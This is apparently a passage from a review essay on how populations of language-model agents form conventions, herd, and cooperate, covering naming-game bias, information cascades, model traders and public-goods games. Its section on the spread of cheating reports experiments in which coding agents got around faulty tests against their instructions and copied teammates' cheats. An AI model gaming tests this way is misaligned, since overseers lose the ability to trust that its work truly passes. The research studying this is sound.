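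Other models vary widely in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents mostly coordinated from the first round and did so nearly perfectly by the end of the repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated. Letting agents exchange messages doesn't reliably help. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but tended to reduce it in the Battle of the Sexes, which had fewer runs.

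Affonso found much less variation among 25 models, whose coordination rates ran from 0.62 to 0.85. But each rate pools six games, including two stag hunts, two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, and matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching. The rate also doesn't measure which outcome the players coordinated on, so two models could have the same rate in the stag hunt even if one always settled on stag and the other on hare.

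### The naming game

If all the equilibria pay the same, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance favours any of them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied this case with the naming game, in which agents have to agree on an arbitrary name. A run goes as follows:

1. The researchers start 24 copies of one model with empty memories and give them a pool of names, such as the letters Q and M.
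2. They draw two agents at random, and each picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's prompt now shows what both agents chose and what they earned. An agent remembers only its last five interactions. The researchers then draw the next pair.

Nothing rewards the group for agreeing, and the agents don't know they are in one. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and Player 2 and asks which name Player 1 should pick, so an agent sees its changing partners as one player. The researchers shuffled the list of names every time to rule out position bias.

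Populations of all four models settled on a single shared name, even when the pool had ten letters. If the letters were interchangeable, each would have won about one run in ten, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to Q and M. The table's second column shows how often an agent with an empty memory named M. The researchers also started populations in full agreement on one letter and had some committed agents always name the other. The last two columns show how many committed agents it took to switch the rest to the other letter.

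| Model | Names M on its first move | Runs ending on M | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the first-move figures differs reliably from 50%, yet populations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 both settled on M in every run. The Llama 3.1 populations could have magnified a slight preference for M that was too small to detect, but Llama 3 named M slightly less than half the time on its first move. The evidence of a collective bias in Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weak, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

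The last two columns measure something close to the quantity in Young's theory, the number of agents who must deviate before a convention gives way. In the three Llama models, M is harder to overturn than Q, and populations usually settle on M. A Llama 3.1 population that starts in full agreement on Q abandons it even without committed agents. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it takes five committed agents to overturn either convention, which fits its nearly even split between the two. The match with the theory is loose, because a committed agent deviates in every round while a mistaken one deviates only briefly. The researchers also ran each test only three to ten times.

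### How neutral agents produce a biased population

Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M through Llama 3.1's first three interactions. On its first move, the agent names M 50.8% of the time. On its second, it almost always repeats a name that matched its partner's and switches after a mismatch, and it does this nearly equally for both letters. Across the four possible memories of the first interaction, it names M 48.7% of the time. Neither figure is distinguishable from an even split, so the first two moves give no reason to predict that the population will settle on M.

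The model starts to treat the two letters differently on the third move. An agent that played M against Q and then Q against M has failed twice, and it next names M with probability 0.848. An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, names Q with probability 0.451. These probabilities would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. The next table makes the same comparison for all four kinds of memory that are common at this point.

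| What the agent remembers | Names M | Names Q after the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on M twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

Agents favor M in every row, though only negligibly in the last two. If the eight memories are equally common, agents name M 56.3% of the time on their third move, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% comes from agents that have failed twice. The model has a clear rule to follow after a success but none after two failures in opposite directions, which may be why a slight preference for one letter can affect its choice in that case.

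If each agent has a 56% chance of choosing M, that is enough to start a feedback loop. Two such agents both choose M about 32% of the time and both choose Q about 19% of the time. Agents repeat choices that matched, so more agents then choose M, and their partners see M more often.

Ashery and colleagues conclude that one can't easily deduce a collective bias by analysing isolated agents. This is true of the usual solo test, in which the agent has no history. But the probabilities 0.848 and 0.451 also describe a single agent, and anyone could obtain them by showing one copy of the model an invented history. The asymmetry is already present in the individual model, and the population determines which histories occur and how often.

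Training a model to follow instructions doesn't seem to cause the asymmetry, and names needn't mean anything for a model to treat them differently. Ashery and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters as names. The model chose one string 50.6% of the time on its first move and 63.0% on its second.

The strength of the collective bias depends on the pair of names. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24 of 40, which could easily be chance. In these three pairs, and in M and Q, the more frequent winner comes first in the alphabet. Four pairs are too few to draw a conclusion from, and other models and words don't follow the pattern.

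### Amplified, created and reversed

Flint and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the naming-game study, used words with social meaning instead of letters in work published in final form in August 2026. They tested four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B) on eleven pairs of words, simulating 1,000 runs with 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair. To make so many runs feasible, they recorded each model's probabilities once for every possible memory and drew the agents' choices from them.

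Individual and collective bias came apart in three ways, and Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o both show all of them:

- **Amplification.** Lone agents lean toward "Mexican" over "American", and populations settle on "Mexican" more often than that lean alone would suggest.
- **Bias from neutrality.** Populations favour "African" over "White", the case described earlier.
- **Reversal.** Populations favour "gay" over "straight", also described earlier, against the lean of lone agents.

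Solo tests may be least useful for predicting whether a population settles on "her" or "his". All four models have nearly the same individual tendency on this pair, yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B populations converge on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations converge on "his".

The strength of the collective bias is equally hard to predict. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B agents are both close to neutral on their first move. In populations of 24, GPT-4o agents show only mild collective biases, while the biases of QwQ-32B agents range from weak to strong, depending on the pair of words. Llama 3.1 populations almost always settle on the same word for a given pair.

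Interaction would amplify even a fixed preference, so a fair test of solo measurement shouldn't require a population to match a lone agent's percentages. Flint and colleagues therefore compared their results with the minimal naming game, a mathematical model in which the preference stays fixed. In their description, each agent keeps an inventory of words. A speaker says a word from its inventory. If the listener already has that word, both agents drop all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. An agent that holds both words picks its favourite with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier interactions.

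That model forecasts a population's outcome from a solo measurement. Its forecasts fit Phi-4 fairly well, and better than they fit the other three language models, though Phi-4's populations depart strongly from them on five of the eleven pairs. The model can't produce a reversal, or a bias among individually neutral agents, because its agents' preferences don't depend on what they remember.

### Larger populations are more predictable

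The number of agents changes the result even when the model, the words and the rules stay the same. The rising share of GPT-4o runs that end on "African", mentioned earlier, comes from populations of these sizes in the simulations by Flint and colleagues:

| Agents | Runs ending on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

(The first figure was 62.6% in the 2025 preprint.) The share grows with population size for every model and pair, until every run that reaches agreement ends on the same word. This takes only two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

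Chance matters less in a large group. If ten neutral agents each pick one of two words, the share picking a given word typically differs from 50% by about 16 percentage points. With 1,000 agents, the typical difference is about 1.6 points. In a small group, a word that gets an early lead by chance quickly fills most of the agents' memories, and the group agrees before other factors can affect the outcome. Such a lead is rare in a large group, where agents keep meeting partners with different histories, so the way they respond to mixed experiences has time to push the population in one direction.

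This is also why a solo measurement is most useful in small populations. An agent with an empty memory follows its individual bias, and in a small population those first moves strongly influence the outcome. In the largest populations they matter less, so a bias measured without any history predicts the outcome less well.

A developer who tests a small group before deploying a large one could therefore be misled. A test on three GPT-4o agents would show "African" winning about 60% of the time, although it is certain to win among 1,000. With Llama 3.1 and the pair "straight" and "gay", a test on fewer than six agents would not show the reversal. Repeating the small test would fix neither problem, because it would only measure the small group more precisely.

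Populations don't always reach agreement. Large Llama 3.1 populations often keep using both "old" and "young", or both "less" and "more", instead of settling on one word. A few small QwQ-32B populations fail to agree on "husband" or "wife". Otherwise, agents that meet one partner at a time reach agreement at every population size Flint and colleagues tried. In De Marzo and colleagues' 2024 experiments, where each agent saw everyone's choice, agreement broke down above a certain group size. Whether a population agrees may therefore depend as much on what its agents can see as on its size.

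### When the first choice did predict the outcome

Measuring agents alone predicted the population's choice best when the individual bias was overwhelming. When Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 70B agents choose from the whole alphabet, agents with empty memories picked "A" far more often than any other letter, and the populations converged on "A".

The third-move analysis suggests why. If a lone agent picks "A" 90% of the time, 81% of first meetings match on "A", and agents almost always repeat a name that has matched. Few of them go through the repeated failures in which Llama 3.1 treated Q and M so differently. With two letters and no initial preference, half of first meetings fail, so the response to failure has far more influence.

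When the pool had ten letters and no "A", Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents favoured some letters on their first move, and their populations generally amplified these preferences. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant initial preference, but their populations still favoured particular letters. Some letters won often even though individual agents had seemed less likely to pick them.

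It is reasonable to guess that a population will settle on the option its agents favour when tested alone if that preference is very strong or the group is very small. If lone agents are neutral, there is no favoured option to predict from. For moderate preferences in larger groups, the guess is sometimes wrong, and the solo measurements don't show when.

### Arbitrary words, identical agents and older models

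These results come from a game in which both options earn the same points and the choice has no other consequences, so small asymmetries have as much influence as they can. In a stag hunt, or in any task where one convention works better, the difference in payoff could easily outweigh a slight attraction to one word. Neither study tested unequal payoffs, so we don't know how large the difference would have to be. Flint and colleagues also chose their words because other research had linked them to bias, and ordinary options might produce weaker effects.

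Flint and colleagues found similar behaviour when they changed the game slightly, with equal rewards and penalties, different memory lengths and different amounts of randomness in the replies. When agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices, bias still arose from neutrality and grew with the number of agents, though they say that reversal needs more testing in this version.

Every population consisted of copies of one model, paired at random. In a mixed population, Phi-4 agents that tend towards "her" would meet GPT-4o agents that tend towards "his", and neither study shows which word would prevail. Agents that mostly interact with a few neighbours might settle on different conventions in different parts of the network. The prompt could also matter, because an agent told that it is one of many and that its partner changes each time would have less reason to treat two failures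 as a pattern in one player's behaviour.

The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Both studies required agents to give the name before the reason, so that their reasoning couldn't influence the choice. That makes the source of the bias easier to study, but a current model would normally reason before answering. An agent that did so might look for a rule its partner would also find, such as taking whichever name comes first in the alphabet. Copies of one model could then agree almost at once, and a researcher would have to measure which rule the model tends to use as well as which name it prefers.

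## When do agents copy those who acted before them?

In the naming game, both agents choose at the same moment and gain by agreeing. In many other tasks, agents act one after another, and later agents can see earlier decisions. A later agent may then copy earlier ones even if nobody rewards agreement, because they may have had information it lacks. This is called herding: agents follow earlier choices instead of their own information or preference. It differs from the conformity described earlier because each agent may hold private information. When an agent copies, its choice doesn't reveal that information to later agents.

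### How one mistake spreads to everyone

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that herding can lead a whole population to the wrong choice even if every member is rational and doesn't care about fitting in. Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model the same year.

Suppose agents choose in turn between A and B, and A is better. Each agent gets a private signal that points to the better option 70% of the time, and each agent sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

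1. The first agent follows its signal.
2. If the second agent's signal agrees with the first agent's choice, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents chose the same option, the third does too, whatever its own signal. If they chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

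If the third agent copies those before it, its choice reveals nothing about its own signal. The fourth agent therefore has no more information than the third had, so it copies too, and so does everyone after it, forming an information cascade.

The first two agents both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × ½ = 0.195. They both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × ½ = 0.595. In the remaining 21% of cases the process starts again. The share of populations that end in a wrong cascade is therefore

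0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 25%

Each agent alone would err 30% of the time, so about 30 of 100 independent agents would be wrong in a typical run. When the agents act in sequence, the average error rate falls slightly, but nearly everyone is wrong in one run out of four and nearly everyone is right in the other three. The population ends in a wrong cascade 74% of the time if the first agent is wrong, compared with 4% if it is right. If 101 agents instead pooled their signals and voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in 10,000 runs.

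The result also depends on what an agent does when the evidence is balanced. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) gives a formula for cascades that start only when one option leads by two choices, which happens if agents always follow their own signal in a tie. With signals that are right with probability *p*, it simplifies to

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

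For *p* = 0.7, about 16% of populations settle on the wrong choice. If agents always copy their predecessor in a tie, everyone repeats the first agent's choice and the figure is 30%. All these agents are equally accurate alone, so a researcher can't predict from their solo accuracy whether the figure will be 16%, 25% or 30%.

Cascades are also fragile. With the coin toss, a third agent whose signal contradicts the first two choices is only 57% sure that those choices are right, and the hundredth agent has no better evidence. One fairly reliable piece of public information can therefore reverse a long run of identical choices. If agents wanted to conform instead, longer runs would usually be harder to reverse.

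### Traders that ignore the other traders

*Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes a review which found that people in laboratory versions of this problem copy others less often than is best for them and follow their private information instead.

The Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found the same tendency in language models, but stronger. It used four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, to repeat a 2009 experiment on 32 finance professionals in London. Eight traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the current price and the earlier trades, and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In every round, each trader says what it would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader is herding if it would buy either way after most others have bought.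 Asking for both answers shows whether a trader copied the others or happened to agree with them.

Herding can be profitable when the price reacts slowly, because earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't yet reflect. If the price fully reflects every trade, there is nothing to gain from copying. The table uses figures from Hansen and Lee's 2026 presentation of the study.

| | Professionals | Models |
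|---|---|---|
| Price reacts fully: follow both signals | 46% | 61% |
| Price reacts fully: herd | 5% | 0% |
| Price reacts slowly: follow both signals | 51% | 97% |
| Price reacts slowly: herd | 6% | 0% |
| Price reacts slowly: herding would pay | 40% | 37% |

A third version, close to the original cascade model, kept the price fixed. The language models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in about a third of them.

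The models avoided herding mostly because they ignored the other traders. In one round, the earlier decisions were four purchases, one sale and one choice not to trade, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded before. The correct values given the earlier decisions were 96 and 83, both above the price, so it should have bought either way. A solo test of how the model responds to its signal would have predicted most of its trades in this experiment, but only because it made so little use of the others' decisions.

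Hansen and Lee also tested the models with a prompt that told them when herding was profitable. The models then herded in 47% of decisions with the slow price, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The models could follow advice to herd, but this doesn't show that they could work out for themselves when to do it. They were also less rational than they appear in the table. When red meant a good signal and green a bad one, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time. All four models are old, and newer ones may make better use of the history.

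*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that model traders, like human investors, expect past price movements to continue. An agent that ignores other agents' trades can therefore still react to the price changes those trades caused, so a market of such agents wouldn't necessarily be stable. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to know whether a market of model traders will develop a bubble.

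### How much weight does a model give to others?

The models in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did use other agents' choices, perhaps because the prompt stated how reliable those choices were. Nine models received a private clue and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 is optimal under probability theory.

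| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Weight on own clue | Weight on an adviser | Follows own clue in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal case | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 40% |
| Diagnosis | 67% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 61% |

In the legal case, the models gave advisers about 1.5 times the weight the evidence justified. An agent with those weights would tend to follow a single predecessor against its own clue, so cascades would start almost at once and on the weakest evidence. In the investment case, an agent would lean toward its own clue. The 61% figure implies that about 23% of populations would then end in a wrong cascade.

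This design separates using information from conforming to the group, because a rational agent has no reason to give an adviser a weight above 1. But each level of accuracy (55% and 70%) came with a different story, so the difference in results could come from the legal and investment settings as much as from the accuracy. The advisers were also lines of text, not other agents, so one agent's mistake could not mislead the next.

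Early agents also have to act on what they know, or later agents can't learn from their choices. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a simulation in which four consumers decide in turn whether to buy a product with a delivery delay. No model reproduced all the human results, partly because the early consumers' choices didn't convey the information that later ones needed. If a simulated population doesn't herd, later agents may be ignoring the earlier choices, or those choices may not contain useful information.

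### Popular songs

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* reports an experiment in which agents did influence one another. The experiment adapts Music Lab, a 2006 study in which people could download unknown songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave each agent a persona with favorite genres. Each agent picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend.

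For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs to recommend without seeing anyone else's choices. Their choices give a very precise solo measurement of the model's preferences, because random halves of these agents produced nearly identical rankings. Eight other populations of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and eight more saw the counts with the songs sorted by popularity.

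Once agents could see the counts, different populations of the same model favored different songs. In all 13 models, when agents saw the ordered list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its solo appeal did. Solo appeal still correlated positively with popularity for every model, but it didn't predict which appealing songs would become popular.

On average, the models' choices moved nine times as far from their independent choices as people's did with counts alone, and four times as far with the ordered list. People's later choices came closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 populations, but the models' choices did not consistently do so. However, with the ordered list, populations of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from one another slightly less than human populations did. Models that scored higher on a general capability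 index herded less.

The comparison with humans is loose, because people listened to real songs while the models read lyrics. A difference in available information also helps explain the contrast with Hansen and Lee's traders. A trader can calculate a value from a signal of known accuracy, while an agent choosing four titles from a list of 48 has little information beyond the titles, its persona and the counts.

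In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) found that an agent's decision to copy others depends on how many have already acted, as well as on the percentage who have. Their agents, which ran on Mistral 7B, were told how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too. If 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini could predict how far posts spread among 1,000 agents after measuring a single agent's response to each combination of numbers, but their predictions were often wrong when they measured only its response to the percentage.

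### Does herding survive real interaction?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) concludes that an earlier herding result was probably an artifact. In the original experiment, a model read a sentence stating how many peers had chosen each answer. The paper redesigned the experiment so that agents took part in a round-table discussion instead, and herding shrank and in some versions vanished. But the redesign also removed the explicit count, so herding may have fallen because of how the agents received the information, not because they interacted. In the song experiment, the counts came from real choices by earlier agents, and herding was strong.

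*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports even stronger copying among agents that handle an application one after another. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, agents agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. Similar models would often agree, and make the same mistakes, without reading one another's decisions, so measuring the copying would require comparing this agreement with how often the agents agree when they decide independently.

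### The spread of cheating

Copying matters more for safety when the earlier agent broke a rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Most of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its automated tests, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking these rules.

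Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of this gap could come from the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat probably tempts its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. Without a planted cheat, 44% of Luna agents cheated, as did 17% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra and 9% of those on GPT-4.1. One planted cheat raised these shares to 96%, 58% and 86%, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

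Luna's starting cheating rate of 44% is far above the 7% measured alone, although neither group had seen a teammate cheat. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts work that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. The solo rate was therefore a poor forecast even before agents interacted, because the solo prompt lacked this sentence.

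Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbors without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

Not all of this cheating spread from the planted agent. On one problem, 11% of agents, or about 21 per network, cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, although the planted agent had only six neighbors. Some may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another experiment, Vaid found that 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did with an empty record. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. The rates of 44% and 2% are therefore averages over very different situations, and one shouldn't expect them to hold for another task.

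A model's resistance to cheating in one experiment may not carry over to another either. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on small open models could lead stronger closed models to cheat. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, whereas the Claude model in Vaid's own experiments was the only one that never cheated.

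### Why did they copy?

At least three things could explain why an agent behaves well alone but cheats after seeing a teammate do it. Its preference may have changed, so that it would now cheat even without an example. It may have learned from the example what the system allows. Or it may be reusing text in its context, as language models often do.

To test whether an example has changed an agent's preference, a researcher has to remove the example. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But the first problem was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the context, and there is little sign of a lasting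 change in preference.

Separating permission from copying requires varying the example and the approval independently. Several of Vaid's experiments on Luna together come close to this:

| What the agent could see | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record | 6% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or sentence | 64% |
| The cheat labeled as accepted, without the sentence | 81% |
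| The cheat and the sentence, without a label | 88% |
| The cheat, the label and the sentence | 96% |

The sentence alone raised cheating a great deal even though it contained no example to copy, which supports the permission explanation. An example without any sign of approval raised cheating even more, but it may still have suggested that teammates tolerate cheating. The rows come from different experiments, so the smaller gaps between them may not mean much.

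A stricter test is to tell agents that the cheat was not allowed. When Vaid told them that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A belief that cheating was allowed can't easily explain these cases. The agents may have been copying, or the example may have shown them how to carry out a cheat they would otherwise have found difficult.

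In the one experiment where Vaid reports checking, every agent that cheated wrote its own code rather than copying word for word. Agents were also somewhat more likely to cheat when the record attributed the cheat to a teammate (84 of 84) than when it presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt (72 of 84), which suggests that the text wasn't all that mattered. But 72 of 84 is still very high, so most of the effect didn't require a teammate.

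The right way to test an agent alone depends on why agents copy. If they respond to permission, a lone agent will behave the same way once its prompt includes the real rules for accepting work. If they respond to examples, the tester has to put an example in the prompt. If working in a team changes their preferences, the tester has to test them again afterward.

The song experiment can't distinguish simple copying from treating the counts as information or permission. Each agent made its choices once and had no earlier experience that could have changed its preference, but it could have used the counts as evidence of quality, as a hint about what the task rewards, or just as numbers to follow. Researchers could test this by showing some agents the same counts and saying that a computer generated them at random. Agents that use counts as evidence should then ignore them.

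## Do cooperative models make cooperative populations?

An agent that copies a popular song doesn't harm the others, but in a social dilemma an agent can gain at the group's expense. Everyone does well if all cooperate, but each agent does even better if it doesn't cooperate while the others do. A measured preference for cooperation should matter most here, because agents have to give up that extra gain to cooperate.

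Researchers have run many such populations, but none of the experiments below first measured what a lone agent prefers without instructions. Most gave agents an attitude in the prompt or inferred one from how the group played. The experiments therefore show how populations behave, but they don't test whether a lone agent's measured preferences predict that behavior.

### When reciprocity pays

Suppose agents meet in random pairs for five rounds, and in each round an agent can pay 1 to give its partner 3. Some agents are reciprocators, which cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. The rest always defect. An agent's total over the five rounds is

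| | Partner reciprocates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 10 | −1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 |

If a share *x* of the population reciprocates, reciprocators earn an average of 10x − (1 − x) = 11x − 1 and defectors earn an average of 3x. Reciprocators earn more when 8x > 1, or when they make up more than 12.5% of the population.

If users replace low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones, reciprocity spreads in a population that starts with 20% reciprocators and dies out in one that starts with 10%. The reciprocators are the same in both populations, so no test of a single agent could show whether reciprocity will spread.

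The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With cost *c*, benefit *b* and *n* rounds, it is

threshold = c / ((n − 1)(b − c))

If the benefit falls from 3 to 1.5, the threshold rises from 12.5% to 50%.

A solo test can also fail to distinguish agents that always cooperate from reciprocators, because the two act alike when their partner cooperates. But in any mix of defectors and agents that always cooperate, the cooperators earn 5 less than the defectors, so they die out.

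In simulations with language models, the outcome also depends on the starting mix. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the more successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the test with four newer models and three styles of prompt. When the starting mix was balanced and agents made no random errors, 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt favored cooperation. When the mix was uneven, up to 77% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's simulations ended with aggressive strategies dominant.

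### Hundreds of agents that run on code

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to large groups. They tell a model to be either collective or selfish, using four synonyms for each. The model describes a strategy in words, then turns it into a program that plays the game. This lets hundreds of agents interact with little compute, and a developer can read each program before anyone uses it.

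The first version of the study, from February 2026, found that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when told to put individual gain first. One plausible explanation, which doesn't require newer models to be greedier, is that they understand the game better and so write selfish strategies that exploit others more effectively. When everyone in a group uses such a strategy, nobody is left to exploit. An older model might cooperate more than is good for its user, which helps the group. But newer models differ from older ones in many other ways that could also explain the result. If this explanation is right, a model could get better at following instructions when tested alone and still produce worse outcomes in a population.

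For the revised version, from May 2026, Willis and colleagues generated 512 strategies per attitude and game from each of three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. This version doesn't compare generations. In their public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit, and the contributions are doubled and split equally among all players. The game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round.

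They also tested every program on every possible history of a shorter game with four players and seven rounds. Gemini's collective strategies cooperated in 39% of these situations, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Gemini's populations were nevertheless the most robust. Groups of only selfish Gemini strategies still did well, while groups of only selfish GPT strategies did almost as badly as the game allows.

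This is because Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, which kept cooperation going. The averages over all possible histories barely show this difference (14% for Gemini, 8% for Claude and 9% for GPT), because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead into the last round, when selfish strategies almost always defect. In the actual game, the last round is only one of twenty. Even an exhaustive test of single programs can therefore be misleading if it mostly weights situations that matter little in play.

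More cooperation isn't always better, either. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, everyone gets a benefit if at least half the group contributes, and any further contributions are wasted. All three models did best when about half the group used collective strategies.

### Why selfish agents spread in large groups

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who switch agents. Each user has one of the three models with one of the two attitudes. After four games, the user compares notes with another user chosen at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

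P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff))

Payoffs run from 0 to 1. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and copies one with the largest possible advantage 73% of the time. A model or attitude also occasionally changes at random. Willis and colleagues call this cultural evolution, because setups spread by imitation. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

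| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

An agent loses more by cooperating in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returns half a unit to the contributor in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Members of an all-collective group can earn enough to attract imitators, but such groups are rarer when groups are larger. If half the population is collective, one in 16 groups of 4 contains only collective agents, while a group of 64 almost never does.

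One can calculate the threshold for strict reciprocators, which keep cooperating only while everyone else in their group does. In this public goods game, they outearn defectors if they make up more than about 30% of the population in groups of 4, but they need to make up more than 95% in groups of 64. The models' strategies are mostly more forgiving, but group size affects them in the same direction. The February version likewise found that bad outcomes became more likely as the benefit of cooperation shrank and populations grew.

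The simulated users care only about payoffs, so real users might switch less readily. The agents' attitudes also came from the prompt, which probably makes their behavior easier to predict. In two-player games, Abels and colleagues found that the attitudes models showed in tests carried over to their play much more reliably when the prompt had specified those attitudes.

### Larger populations can also favor cooperation

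Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found the opposite effect of size because they changed the number of agents in the population while keeping groups at six. In their game, each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, or a fair share of 20 each, everyone loses what they kept with a probability that the researchers varied. Five current models chose their own moves, and the researchers used the payoffs to simulate which model would spread by imitation.

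All six agents in a group face the same risk, so one that contributes less than the others always earns more on average, unless everyone is certain to lose everything. If those six agents are the whole population, imitation therefore favors the lowest contributor, which here was Qwen3 235B. When the risk of loss was 90%, the models that imitation selected reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random.

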